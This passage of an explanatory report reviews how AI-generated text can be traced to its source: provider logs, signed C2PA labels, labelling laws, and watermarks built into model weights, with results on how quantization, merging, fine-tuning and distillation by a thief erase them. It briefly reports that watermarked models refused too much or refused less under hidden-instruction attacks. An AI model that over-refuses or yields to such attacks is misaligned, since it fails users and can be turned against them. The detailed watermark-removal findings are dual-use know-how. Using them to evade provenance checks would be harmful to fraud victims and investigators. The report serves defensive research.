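Retention periods limit the search further. Suppose a fraudster generates the flood appeal through an API on 1 October and a victim reports it on 15 November. With a 30-day limit, the provider has already deleted its copy unless a classifier flagged the request, and a polite request for a charity appeal would not trigger one.

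Keeping every answer for longer would help investigators but reduce everyone else's privacy. The database would hold medical questions, legal drafts and private letters, which someone could obtain by breaking in or through a court order. Even a search tool that returns only "match" or "no match" leaks information. Someone who suspected a colleague of drafting a complaint with ChatGPT could submit likely versions until one matched. Krishna and colleagues recognised this risk and suggested returning only yes-or-no results and limiting how many searches a person can make. No large provider appears to offer outsiders such a search.

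Published investigations tend to start with a suspicious account and then search for its output online. Anthropic identified an account linked to Russian state media and found a post by Sputnik Africa on X that matched Claude's text exactly. It also found a match in a Telegram post with about 2,000 views. These matches are strong evidence that the text of those posts came from Claude, but Anthropic couldn't tell what share of the outlets' total output had passed through Claude.

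The provider's database doesn't record text generated by a stolen copy, so a search for that text should find nothing. Krishna and colleagues' method therefore depends on the provider's control of the model as much as SynthID-Text does, even though it doesn't change the wording.

### Labels and signed metadata

Providers can also attach information to a text without changing how the model chooses words. The simplest form is a visible notice, such as "AI-generated", which the app displays beside the answer or adds at the end. Anyone who copies only the answer leaves the notice behind.

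Signed metadata is harder to fake. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. Its label is called a manifest, and software creates and checks one in four steps:

1. The provider's software writes a statement of which tool made the file and when.
2. It computes a hash of the content, a short string that changes completely if the content changes at all.
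3. It signs the statement and the hash with a private key that belongs to the provider.
4. A reader's software recomputes the hash and uses the provider's public certificate to check the signature.

If a fraudster changes the bank details in a signed appeal, the new hash won't match the signed one. The manifest therefore protects against a false claim that the provider's tool produced the altered version. But the fraudster can simply delete the manifest, and the text will then look like any other.

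Plain text has no room for a manifest, unlike image files and PDFs, so recent versions of the C2PA standard encode the manifest in invisible characters. Unicode, the standard list of characters that computers use, includes 256 "variation selectors", which normally set which of two forms a symbol takes and don't appear on the screen. Each can stand for one of the 256 values of a byte, so a string of them can encode a whole manifest. A short script or a website that cleans up pasted text can strip them out. Retyping the text or taking a screenshot also removes them.

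Software adds all of these labels after the model has produced the answer. A thief who runs the weights with other software gets the answer without any notice, manifest or added characters.

The exception is a character that the model has learned to produce. In April 2025 the education company Rumi noticed that some new ChatGPT models were using unusual space characters that look like ordinary spaces. OpenAI told Rumi that this was a side effect of training and not a watermark. A stolen copy would produce the same characters because the tendency is stored in the weights, but one search-and-replace would remove them from the text.

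Labels have one advantage over watermarks if intruders reach the provider's systems. A signing key, unlike a watermark key, can stay inside a separate security device that signs data without revealing the key. An intruder could still make the device sign false manifests during the break-in. Afterwards, the provider could have the certificate revoked so that checking software could reject new manifests signed with it.

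### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems to mark generated text, images, audio and video as artificial in a machine-readable way. The marks must be effective, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The duty doesn't cover tools that only assist with standard editing, such as spelling correction. Amendments that the EU institutions agreed in May 2026 gave providers until 2 December to comply for systems already on the market before August.

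Article 50 also requires users of the systems to disclose that a text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Breaking either rule can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice fills in the technical detail. Its first draft, which the European Commission published in December 2025, called for companies to combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark, on the grounds that no single technique is sufficient. The second draft, in March 2026, kept both and made two other measures optional for companies: logging their output and storing fingerprints of it for later matching.

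The AI Act exempts much open-source software, but it expressly applies Article 50 to open-source systems. However, the article covers providers of AI "systems", and an open-weight model's file of weights is only a component of one. On the usual reading, the main duty falls on the company that builds a chatbot from the weights. That company needs a mark that works in its own software, and the model's developer can't control which sampler the company uses. The code's first draft tried to solve this by asking developers of open-weight models to put a mark into the weights during training.

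California and China have chosen different targets:

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older systems | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
| Generated text | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Main duty | Machine-readable marks | Hidden marks, optional visible ones and a free detection tool | Visible labels and labels in file metadata |
| Open weights | Open-source systems covered | Duties for download sites from 2027 | No separate regime |

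California's AI Transparency Act covers only images, video and audio from services with more than a million monthly users. From 1 January 2027, a 2025 amendment also bars sites that offer models for download from knowingly offering a system that doesn't add the required hidden marks. This could give such a site a reason to remove a stolen image generator, but not a stolen model that only writes text.

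China's labelling rules let a service give a user text without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the service must then keep a record of who received the text for at least six months. Platforms that distribute content must check files for hidden labels, and must mark a post as suspected AI content if they find signs of AI generation but no label. The rules also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels.

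A thief who is already breaking the law by using the weights is unlikely to label a scam, so these laws can help only through what they put in place before the theft. They have already led providers to watermark more of their text. They also give companies a reason to build working detectors and decide who may use them before an emergency rather than during one.

The laws do much less to encourage marks in the stolen files themselves. A company that serves a closed model can comply with Article 50 by watermarking in the sampler and attaching metadata, which are cheaper than retraining the model and easier to update. Developers who give their weights away face most of the pressure to mark them. The owners of the closed models that a thief would most want to steal therefore have the least legal reason to mark their weights.

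## Watermarks built into the weights

A developer can also change the weights themselves, so that an ordinary sampler produces marked text and a thief carries the mark away with the file. Gloaguen and colleagues set out the difference formally. A watermark in the sampler takes the model's next-token probabilities at every step and returns altered ones. A weight watermark makes its change once, before anyone uses the model:

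θ′ = g(θ, ξ)

Here θ is the original set of weights, ξ is the secret key, *g* is the marking method and θ′ is the marked set of weights. The marked model computes slightly different probabilities from the original, no matter who runs it. If a thief runs it with a freely available sampler to write the flood appeal, the developer can use the key to test the appeal for the watermark.

The developer still has the original, unmarked weights and usually some checkpoints from earlier in training. A thief who copies any of these gets a model without the watermark. The intruders at Fireworks, for example, reached unfinished models.

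### Learning from a watermarked teacher

In 2024 Chenchen Gu and colleagues showed that a model can learn to produce a watermark through distillation. The developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher whose sampler adds a green-list or Gumbel watermark, so that the student learns to produce the watermark itself. The student can start as an unmarked copy of the same model.

The simpler version needs only the teacher's text. The teacher writes a large set of watermarked texts, *D*, and training makes them more probable under the student by reducing this loss:

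L_text = E_{x∼D} [ −Σ_t ln p_θ(x_t | x_<t) ]

The term p_θ(x_t | x_<t) is the probability the student assigns to each token given the tokens before it. Suppose the teacher's green list has raised the probability of "today" after "Please give" from 24% to 71%, and the teacher samples "today". A student that still assigns it 24% has a loss of 1.41 on that token, which falls to 0.35 once the student's probability reaches 71%.

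The second version compares all the probabilities at each step instead of one chosen token:

L_prob = E_x [ Σ_t KL( f(p_teacher(· | x_<t), ξ) ‖ p_θ(· | x_<t) ) ]

The function *f* applies the watermark to the teacher's probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_i q_i ln(q_i / p_i), which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. In the example, it starts at 0.47 and falls as the student learns. The student learns more from each token with this method, but the method requires the teacher's full probabilities, which the developer has for its own models.

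The developer can then use the teacher's detector on the student's text. In *Mark Your LLM*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) distilled green-list and Gumbel watermarks into Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. Before any further changes, the p-values for the models' text ranged from about one in a billion to one in a trillion.

Green lists are hard to learn because they are arbitrary. No pattern in the language determines whether "today" is green after "give", so the student has to memorise the list for every preceding token. With LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a rule based on one preceding token has 32,000 lists. A rule based on two has about a billion, one for each pair of tokens, and most pairs will rarely or never appear in training.

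Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenMarkX* that a student model trained on a two-token rule reached an AUC of only 0.54, even with a strong watermark. The AUC is the probability that a random marked text scores higher than a random unmarked one, so 0.5 is chance. SynthID-Text hashes the last four tokens, and that rule would probably be even harder to teach to a model.

Even watermarks with one-token rules weaken when a student model learns them from a teacher. In a test on an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, the teacher's watermark had an AUC of 0.99 and the student's only 0.84. Doubling the boost, δ, from 1 to 2 raised the student's AUC to 0.99, but also raised the perplexity of its text from 4.1 to 5.0. Perplexity measures how poorly a separate scoring model predicts a text. A value of 4 means that the scoring model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among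 four equally likely tokens. Lower is usually better, though repetitive text also gets a low value.

### Secret noise in the output scores

*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, by Christ, Gunn and colleagues, describes a way to watermark a model without training it. In some models, the last layer adds a constant, called a bias, to each token's score. The method adds a secret number, Δ_i, to the bias of each token in the vocabulary, drawing each number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε.

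For example, the secret numbers might be −0.3 for "generously", 0.6 for "today" and 0.1 for "now". After "Please give", the probability of "today" rises from 24% to about 43%, and the probability of "generously" falls from 67% to 47%. Unlike the green lists of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, these numbers are the same after every word.

The detector collects the set *S* of distinct tokens in a text and adds up their secret numbers. It flags the text if there are enough distinct tokens and

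Σ_{i∈S} Δ_i ≥ τ ε² |S|

The secret numbers of the tokens in unmarked text should average 0. If a marked model had many equally likely tokens to choose from at every step, the average would be ε². The parameter τ sets how much of ε² the average must reach for the detector to flag the text.

Gloaguen and colleagues restate the test as a z-score, and their version differs from the original. It adds up the noise for all the tokens, repeats included, and divides by σ|x|, where σ is their symbol for ε and |x| is the length of the text. That divisor can't be right for a z-score, because the sum of *n* independent noise values has a standard deviation of σ√n. For a text of 100 different tokens, their formula gives a result ten times too small. The original has no such divisor, since it compares the sum with a threshold. A correct z-score over distinct tokens would be

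z = Σ_{i∈S} Δ_i / (ε√|S|)

In the ideal case this equals ε√|S|, or 5 for a text with 100 distinct tokens and an ε of 0.5. Real text has less entropy, so the value is lower. On OPT-1.3B, Christ and colleagues detected at least 80% of responses of about 300 tokens when ε was 0.5 or more. They excluded responses with fewer than 20 distinct tokens.

They also prove that an attacker can't remove the mark without badly damaging the text. The theorem depends on several assumptions:

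- The attacker knows nothing about the original biases except what the marked ones reveal. From the attacker's point of view, the originals are normally distributed around the marked values, with a standard deviation of ε.
- The attacker changes only the biases in the last layer.
- The text has enough distinct tokens, and for a fixed share of them the model spread its probability fairly evenly over the plausible choices.
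- At those points the attacker's model gives probabilities close to the original model's.

The proof also treats the secret numbers of the tokens in a text as independent. If these assumptions hold, removing the watermark requires a change to the biases nearly √n times as large as the change that added it, where *n* is the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, √n is about 220.

The assumption about the attacker's knowledge fails for many real models. Llama, Qwen and Mistral models have no biases in the last layer, so a thief who found biases there would guess that the original values were all zero and delete the added ones. The guarantee is also weak for short texts. With an ε of 0.3, the theorem's bound allows the detector to miss up to about 44% of texts with 100 distinct tokens, and most responses in the experiments had fewer than 100.

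### Secret noise in existing weights

GaussMark, which Adam Block, Alexander Rakhlin and Ayush Sekhari published in 2025, doesn't add extra biases to the model. Instead, it adds a small random number to each of a selection of existing weights, and the owner keeps the list of those numbers as the key, ξ. The model file has the same arrays with slightly different values, so it contains no extra part for a thief to delete.

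The test uses the gradient of the text's log-probability. For each of the chosen weights, the gradient gives the rate at which the log-probability of the text would rise if that weight rose slightly. The detector computes it on the original model and compares it with the key:

ψ(y) = ξ · ∇ln p(y) / (σ ‖∇ln p(y)‖)

Here *y* is the text and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The added noise makes the marked model more likely to write some texts. In those texts, each weight's gradient tends to have the same sign as the noise added to that weight, so the products in the numerator are mostly positive.

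Suppose only three weights carry noise, 0.12, −0.08 and 0.05, with a σ of 0.1, and the gradient for the flood appeal is 2, −1 and 2. The products of noise and gradient add up to 0.42, and the gradient has a length of 3, so ψ is 0.42 / (0.1 × 3), or 1.4. In unmarked text ψ follows a standard normal distribution, so a threshold of 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1%. This appeal falls below the threshold, but a real mark covers far more weights, which makes the test stronger.

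The 1% rate follows from the mathematics, so a developer doesn't need a sample of unmarked text to establish it. But the rate is again an average over all possible keys, so a developer with one key faces the problem that Dao and colleagues found in sampler watermarks.

Stronger noise makes the mark easier to detect and the text worse. Zhao, Wu and Block (2025), in *MarkTune*, get round part of this trade-off by starting with weak GaussMark noise and then training the model to strengthen the signal. The model writes texts, the software computes ψ for each one, and reinforcement learning makes texts with a high ψ more likely. The training maximises

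J = E[ψ(y)] − λL

where *L* is a penalty for poor text and λ sets its weight. Developers usually use such a penalty to hold a model close to its starting point. That works against a watermark, which has to move the model, and when Zhao and colleagues tried it the result was no better than plain GaussMark at equal quality. They instead held the model close to human writing or to a stronger model from the same family.

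### Rules that a model can learn or carry

Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, return to green lists but build them into the matrix that turns the model's internal state into token scores. In an ordinary model the scores are *Uh*, where *h* is a list of numbers that represents the text so far and *U* is the matrix. OpenStamp changes this to

scores = (U + GSP)h

The three added matrices work from right to left. *P* rearranges *h* so that passages with similar meanings end up close together. *S* uses the result to select from a fixed number of green lists, often blending several, and *G* adds the boost to the tokens on those lists. The developer multiplies the three matrices and adds the product to *U* beforehand, so the file contains a single matrix of the usual size.

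The detector measures how much more probable the text is under the marked model than under the original:

LLR(y) = (1/T) Σ_t ln [ p_marked(y_t | y_<t) / p_original(y_t | y_<t) ]

If the mark raises the probability of "today" from 24% to 71%, that token contributes 1.06 when it appears. "Generously", which falls from 67% to 26%, contributes −0.94. Marked text contains more of the favoured tokens, so its average score is higher. The score's usual level in unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it, so the score has no p-value and the developer has to set the threshold from examples.

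OpenMark, the main method in the OpenMarkX paper, addresses the problem of arbitrary lists with a small network that reads the previous ten words and gives each token in the vocabulary a preference between −1 and 1. The teacher adds these preferences, multiplied by δ, to its scores, and the student learns to match the teacher. The network trains at the same time as the student, so its preferences shift towards a rule that the student can learn.

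Without penalties, the network would set every preference to zero, which is the easiest rule to learn. The penalties keep the preferences away from zero, balance them across the vocabulary and prevent any token from always being favoured. To test a text, the detector runs the trained network on it and averages the preferences for its tokens. When Xue and colleagues replaced the trained rule with a fixed one from another neural network, detection fell from 92% to 86% and perplexity rose from 4.2 to 4.6.

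### Detection on unmodified models

The table gives the share of 200-token texts that each detector caught at a 1% false-positive rate, with the perplexity of the text in brackets. Zhao and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, Xue and colleagues used Llama 3, and Bakshi and colleagues used Llama 2. Bakshi and colleagues compared the schemes at a similar perplexity of about 13. The papers used different scoring models and texts, so the perplexities are comparable only within a column.

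| Scheme | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3, 8B | Llama 2, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | (4.92) | (3.6) | – |
| SynthID-Text, in the sampler | 98.6% (5.05) | – | – |
| Distilled green list | 76.2% (5.54) | 83% (4.9) | 45–55% |
| Noise in output scores | – | – | About 87% |
| GaussMark | 78.8% (5.16) | – | 45–55% |
| MarkTune | 96.4% (5.04) | – | – |
| OpenMark | – | 92% (4.2) | – |
| OpenStamp | – | – | 99.9% |

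Each scheme ranks first among the weight watermarks in its own paper. The older schemes' results vary widely between tests, which suggests that much depends on the settings. Still, the three newer schemes do much better than the older ones, and on Qwen3-4B MarkTune came within about two percentage points of SynthID-Text. A weight watermark no longer has to be much weaker than one in the sampler, at least until someone alters the model.

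An earlier scheme that trains the model and its detector together couldn't produce a usable watermark under ordinary sampling, so Zhao et al. and Bakshi et al. both left it out of their comparisons.

Xue and colleagues also measured how often their detector raises false alarms. With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, it flagged 1.06% of new human-written texts, 1.28% of texts from the same model without the watermark, and 0.82% of texts from an unrelated Qwen model. They then watermarked three different models separately. Each detector flagged 91% to 92% of its own model's texts and at most 1.3% of the others', which is good evidence that such watermarks can be used to distinguish marked models from one another.

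Detection is easier in these tests than it would be in an investigation. The models mostly continued news articles or web pages, where many next tokens are plausible. The largest model in the three papers, Microsoft's phi-4, has 14 billion weights, and leading closed models are probably far larger. If larger models have fewer likely choices for the next token, as Dathathri and colleagues suggest, they leave less room for a weight watermark too.

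### What each detector needs

An investigator usually has the suspicious text but not the prompt. GaussMark's original formula includes the prompt, and Xue and colleagues object to this dependence, but Zhao and colleagues ran GaussMark without the prompt and still detected 79% of texts from the Qwen model and 71% from Llama 2. Bakshi and colleagues also tested OpenStamp without prompts.

| Scheme | Needed besides the text | Basis of the false-positive rate |
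|---|---|---|
| Distilled green list | Key | Formula |
| Noise in output scores | List of secret numbers | Formula or sample of unmarked text |
| GaussMark, MarkTune | Key, original model | Formula |
| OpenStamp | Original and marked models | Sample of unmarked text |
| OpenMark | Small trained network, general text-embedding model | Sample of human text |

The developer could give a text-only detector to the police or a platform, but the key might leak. A detector that runs the model has to stay with the developer, who must also keep the original weights for as long as texts may need checking. GaussMark and MarkTune run the model forwards to compute the text's probability, then partly backwards to compute the gradient. OpenStamp needs only one forward run, because the marked and original models differ only in the last matrix.

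That is affordable for one suspicious appeal. Screening every post on a large platform this way would cost much more than counting green tokens.

### Radioactivity and what a match proves

A watermark can also spread to models that the developer never marked, because a model trained on watermarked text picks up part of the pattern. Tom Sander and colleagues named this effect "radioactivity" in 2024. With access to the new model's weights, they could detect the pattern with a p-value below 0.00001 even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

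Such a trace may be far too faint to find in one text but clear across many. Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green and the new model picks green tokens 26% of the time instead of 25%. The expected z is only 0.33 in a 200-token text, but about 10 in 200,000 tokens of the new model's output. Radioactivity is therefore better for showing that a rival trained on a model's answers than for tracing a single message.

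The effect is much stronger if the new model learns from full probabilities. Zhao and colleagues distilled a MarkTune-marked model into an unmarked one with the same design, and the new model's text was almost as detectable as the teacher's. A thief could distill a stolen model this way, because the weights give the full probabilities.

Text that matches a weight watermark may come from the official service, a stolen copy, or another model that learned from either of them. To rule out the official service, a developer could use two watermarks with separate keys, one in the weights and one in the sampler. Text from the service would carry both, while text from a stolen copy with an ordinary sampler would carry only the weight watermark.

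This arrangement would give an investigator positive evidence, which the absence of a sampler watermark can't provide. It still works only if the sampler's detector rarely misses the provider's own text. A developer would also have to test how the two marks affect each other, since both rely on the same entropy.

### Costs for a lab that keeps its weights

A lab that never plans to release its weights would watermark them only in case they were stolen, and every customer would use the watermarked model in the meantime.

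The effect on text quality varies. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, MarkTune raised perplexity by 2% to 4%, about as much as SynthID-Text did. OpenMark raised it by about 17% on Llama 3. For comparison, when Nemecek and colleagues tested SynthID-Text on two other models, perplexity fell by 0.3%, and on one of those models changing the random seed had a larger effect.

Standard benchmarks show little harm from watermarking. OpenMark lowered accuracy by at most 0.43 percentage points on four tests of reasoning and mathematics. But when Xue and colleagues watermarked an agent, a model that takes several steps and uses tools to answer a question, its accuracy fell by 8.4% in relative terms, which would be a large loss for a lab that sells agents.

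The amount of training depends on the scheme. GaussMark only adds noise, and OpenStamp fits a few matrices without retraining the language model. Distillation, OpenMark and MarkTune need an extra round of training for each model the lab marks. None of these schemes slows generation, because sampling works as usual.

A weight watermark is in one respect easier to keep secret than a sampler watermark, because the serving software never needs its key. The lab can keep the key and the unmarked weights on a separate, offline system. An intruder who reached only the serving machines would then get the marked weights and nothing that reveals the mark. If the thief also obtained the unmarked weights, the watermark would be useless, because the thief could run those instead.

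A leaked key is harder to replace when the watermark is built into the weights, because the lab would have to mark the model again, and a copy that is already stolen would keep the old mark. Anyone with the leaked key could forge that mark in other text.

The possible effect on safety behaviour may be the most serious drawback, but the evidence comes from sampler watermarks. Verma (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, tested two schemes on several models. Some models became more helpful but less safe, while others refused too much. These shifts remained after allowing for the change in perplexity, so a lab can't rule them out by checking that the text still reads well. Generating two to four answers and letting a separate model choose the best largely restored the original behaviour, but the extra answers take more compute.

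Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax* reports that SynthID-Text changed how accurately six models used tools and weakened their refusals when an attacker hid instructions in the material they were reading. Lasso sells security products for AI systems, so it has an interest in finding such problems, but its result is consistent with Verma's.

A weight watermark changes the probabilities themselves, so it could plausibly cause similar shifts. The main tests of MarkTune, OpenStamp and OpenMark cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, but not whether a model still refuses dangerous requests. A careful lab would have to repeat its safety tests on the watermarked version of every model before serving it.

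### Whether any leading lab does this

No leading lab is publicly known to watermark its closed models' weights. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), the final EU code requires an imperceptible watermark in generated text of 200 tokens or more, but a hosted service can add one during sampling instead of building it into the weights.

A lab could have marked its weights without announcing it. Secrecy would help, because a thief who didn't suspect a mark would have less reason to try to remove it. The public examples come from research. Bakshi and colleagues, for instance, released marked versions of four open-weight models with their code.

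## How well weight watermarks survive changes to the model

Anyone who downloads or steals a marked model can change its weights. Durability is how well a weight watermark survives such changes, measured by how often the detector still finds it in the changed model's text. Robustness is how well the watermark survives changes to the text itself.

Gloaguen and colleagues surveyed the research and the popular models on Hugging Face and picked out four common kinds of change:

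- Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, often 8 or 4 instead of 16, so that the model fits on a smaller machine.
- Pruning sets some of the weights to zero to save memory.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more related models, for instance by averaging them, to get the abilities of each.
- Fine-tuning trains the model further on new text, often to specialise it in a subject.

Full fine-tuning can alter every weight. A method called LoRA, which needs less compute, leaves the original weights as they are and trains small matrices to add to them.

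### The first systematic test

Gloaguen and colleagues put several watermarks into Llama-2-7B and changed each marked model in these ways. Each changed model then generated 100 completions of 200 tokens each, prompted with the openings of news articles. The table gives the share of texts that the detector flagged as watermarked at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Change to the model | Distilled green list | GaussMark | Noise in output scores |
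|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 4-bit quantization | 98–99% | 95–97% | 98–99% |
| Pruning half the weights | 98–100% | 91–97% | – |
| Even merge with the unmarked model | 50% | 68% | 93% |
| LoRA on web text, 500 steps | 76% | 86% | 94% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% | 24% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% | 23% |
| Full fine-tuning on maths, 500 steps | 75% | 69% | 67% |
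| Full fine-tuning on maths, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% | 51% |

A 5% false-positive rate is too lenient for most investigations. The researchers acknowledge this and say they chose the rate to suit the current strength of weight watermarks. With 100 texts per setting, chance can move a result near 50% by about ten percentage points either way, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

Quantization and pruning barely affected watermark detection. People use both to shrink a model while changing its output as little as possible, which also preserves the watermark.

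Merging with the unmarked model dilutes the watermark. In a simple weighted average, the merged weights are

θ_merged = θ_0 + (1 − t)(θ_marked − θ_0)

where θ_0 is the unmarked model and *t* is its share of the mixture. An even merge therefore keeps half of the change that carries the watermark. As the unmarked share rose from 30% to 90%, detection of the distilled green list fell from 82% to 4%, no better than the false-positive rate.

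The test used a variant that moves along an arc between the two models instead of a straight line. This makes little difference for two nearly identical sets of weights. But the noise in the output scores comes from extra biases that the unmarked model lacks, and an even merge keeps 71% of that noise with this variant, compared with 50% along a straight line. This helps explain the 93% in the table, and a simple average might well give a lower figure.

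Full fine-tuning on general web text did the most damage, cutting detection of the distilled green list from 99% to 35% after 500 steps. Each step used 32 passages of up to 512 tokens, so the whole run took at most about 8 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with what developers use to train a model originally.

### Why fine-tuning erases the mark

Fine-tuning teaches a model to match new text, which normally has no watermark. Suppose a green list has raised the probability of "today" after "Please give" from 24% to 71%. If "today" follows those words only a quarter of the time in the new text, training gradually brings the probability back towards 24%. Xue and colleagues tested this explanation by fine-tuning a marked model on two kinds of text. Detection collapsed when the new text was unmarked but held up when it carried the same watermark.

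Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, give an approximate formula for the loss. It applies to detectors like OpenStamp's, which compare the marked model with the original:

change in average evidence per token ≈ Cov(d, r)

*d* is the amount the watermark adds to each token's score, and *r* is the amount the later modification adds. The covariance is negative if the modification mostly lowers the scores that the watermark raised.

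The direction of a change matters more than its size. When Shekhar and colleagues pruned 30% of the weights of Llama-2-7B, the gap between the largest and smallest change in a token's score averaged 7.9. After 500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning on web text, the average gap was not much larger, at 10.4. But pruning removed at most about 0.01 units of evidence per token, while fine-tuning removed 0.21. Over a 64-token text, fine-tuning therefore removes 13.5 units, about three times the 4.6 that their detector requires to flag a text.

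For the same reason, fine-tuning on a narrow subject does less damage to the watermark in text on other subjects. Maths problems rarely contain phrases like "Please give", so training on them has little effect on what the model writes after that phrase in a charity appeal. In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, the distilled green list was still detectable in 99% of news texts after 2,500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning on maths.

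The watermark fades much faster in text on the subject of the fine-tuning than in other text. When Gloaguen and colleagues tested the maths-tuned models on maths answers instead of news, none of the watermarks was durable. Bakshi and colleagues found a similar pattern after fine-tuning Llama-2-7B to follow instructions. At a 1% false-positive rate, OpenStamp's detector detected the watermark in all the news texts but only 70% of the answers to instructions. For the distilled green list, the figures were 95% and 9%.

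People usually fine-tune a model for the kind of text they want from it, so testing the watermark on news articles can make it look more durable than it will be in practice.

### Results for newer schemes

Several newer schemes try to resist fine-tuning. OpenMark adds a training penalty that makes the mark less sensitive to the kind of weight change that erases it. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) presents a watermark designed for stolen weights. It works on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many small sub-networks, called experts. The developer trains three secretly chosen experts to favour a green list of tokens. To test a text, the developer runs it through the marked model, finds the positions where those experts were active and counts the green tokens that follow.

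Shekhar and colleagues, who did not help develop OpenStamp, retested it on short texts. The table compares their results for OpenStamp and the distilled green list where they tested both.

| Scheme and study | Model | Texts | Fine-tuning | Detected | Distilled green list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMark, Xue and colleagues | Llama 3, 8B | 200 tokens, 5% false positives | Maths, 300 steps | 70% | 48% |
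| OpenMark, Xue and colleagues | Llama 3, 8B | 200 tokens, 5% false positives | Maths, 1,500 steps | 37% | 23% |
| Marked experts, te Lintelo and colleagues | Two mixture-of-experts models | 300 tokens, 1% false positives | 1,000 steps | 60–66% | 17–19% |
| OpenStamp, Shekhar and colleagues | Llama 2, 7B | 64 tokens, at most 1% false positives | Web text, LoRA, 500 steps | 29% | – |
| OpenStamp, Shekhar and colleagues | Mistral, 7B | 64 tokens, at most 1% false positives | Web text, LoRA, 500 steps | 12% | – |

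Of the earlier methods, the distilled green list had the best results in both rows of Xue and colleagues' table. At a 1% false-positive rate, OpenMark's detection rate falls to 43% after 300 steps and 17% after 1,500.

These figures can be compared only within a row, because detection rates depend on the model and settings. Gloaguen and colleagues detected the distilled green list in 75% of news texts after 500 steps of full fine-tuning on maths. Xue and colleagues used the same maths collection and false-positive rate, but a newer model and different settings, and detected it in only 48% of texts after 300 steps. That 27-point gap is larger than OpenMark's lead over the older scheme.

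Bakshi and colleagues found that the OpenStamp watermark weakened over 2,500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning on web text but remained easier to detect than three older watermarks. Shekhar and colleagues detected it much less often after 500 steps, partly because they used texts about a third as long and a fixed threshold. The mark had not vanished, since a random text from the fine-tuned Llama model still scored higher than a random unmarked text 97.5% of the time. A threshold suited to the weakened mark would have caught more texts, but a developer who has never seen the thief's copy can't easily choose one.

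In the retest, fine-tuning did not change the matrix that holds OpenStamp's mark, but the mark still faded because changes to the rest of the model altered the matrix's inputs. Protecting the marked weights from change is therefore not enough to preserve the mark.

A strong mark also lasts longer because its detection rate has further to fall before the mark is lost. Zhao and colleagues found that MarkTune weakened no faster than GaussMark or the distilled green list under LoRA fine-tuning on web text. It started from a higher detection rate, and much of its text was still detectable after 1,500 steps.

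More training on the watermark may also help it survive, up to a point. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled a green list into GPT-2, a small early model, using about 9 billion tokens instead of 40 million. After 500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text, detection at a 1% false-positive rate was 90% instead of 74%. After 2,500 steps, it was 63% instead of 47%. Most of the benefit came early in the watermark training, and a model trained on about 1.4 billion tokens kept its mark better than some trained for longer.

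### A watermark trained to survive merging

Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, tackle dilution directly. At each training step, their software temporarily merges the model being marked with the unmarked original, in random proportions:

θ_M = αθ + (1 − α)θ_0

It then measures how well the merged model reproduces the watermark, and adjusts only θ, the model the developer will release. Because α can be as low as 0.1, θ learns a watermark that still works after merging has averaged most of it away.

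The test used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Before merging, the detection rate on English text was 98.0% for the new method and 98.7% for ordinary distillation of a green list, both at a 1% false-positive rate. The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of each marked model on maths and another on German, and merged the two copies in equal proportions.

| Text from the merged model | Ordinary distillation | Merge-resistant training |
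|---|---|---|
| English | 35% | 47% |
| German | 22% | 70% |
| Maths | 8% | 53% |

With the new method, the merged model's mark was easier to detect than either parent's, probably because each parent had lost the mark mainly in its own subject, so merging halved the loss. The improvement can be even larger for other watermarks. When Scharff and colleagues merged a model evenly with its unmarked original, detection of a distilled Gumbel watermark fell to about 7% with ordinary training but stayed at about 88% with theirs.

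The method does little to help the watermark survive fine-tuning alone. After the German fine-tuning, and before any merge, the detector caught only 17% of German texts and 34% of English ones, about the same as with ordinary distillation. The mark also lowers the model's quality. The perplexity of English text rose from 3.8 for the unmarked model to 5.7, compared with 5.4 for ordinary distillation, and scores on standard benchmarks fell by up to three points.

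The same arithmetic can add a watermark to a model. In *WAPITI*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) subtracted a base model's original weights from its watermarked ones and added the difference to its fine-tuned versions. This could suit a lab that sells many specialised versions, because it would train the watermark only once. The watermarked versions kept nearly all of their specialised ability, and the detector reached an AUC of 0.92. Chen and colleagues also presented the method as a defence against fine-tuning, but Gloaguen and colleagues criticise the paper for not testing the watermark on the subjects the models were fine-tuned for.

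### What a thief would change

Most research on watermark durability concerns open-weight models, which people download to adapt. Merged models alone number more than 40,000 on Hugging Face. But a thief who takes a leading lab's finished model may have no reason to alter it, because it already follows instructions, writes in many languages and probably performs better than anything the thief could make from it.

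A thief is most likely to quantize the model, because leading models are expensive to run and lower precision reduces the hardware needed. Quantization is also the change that weight watermarks survive best. A thief might instead distill the stolen model into a smaller one to save money. Te Lintelo and colleagues still detected the watermark in 79% to 81% of texts after distilling marked mixture-of-experts models into ordinary ones.

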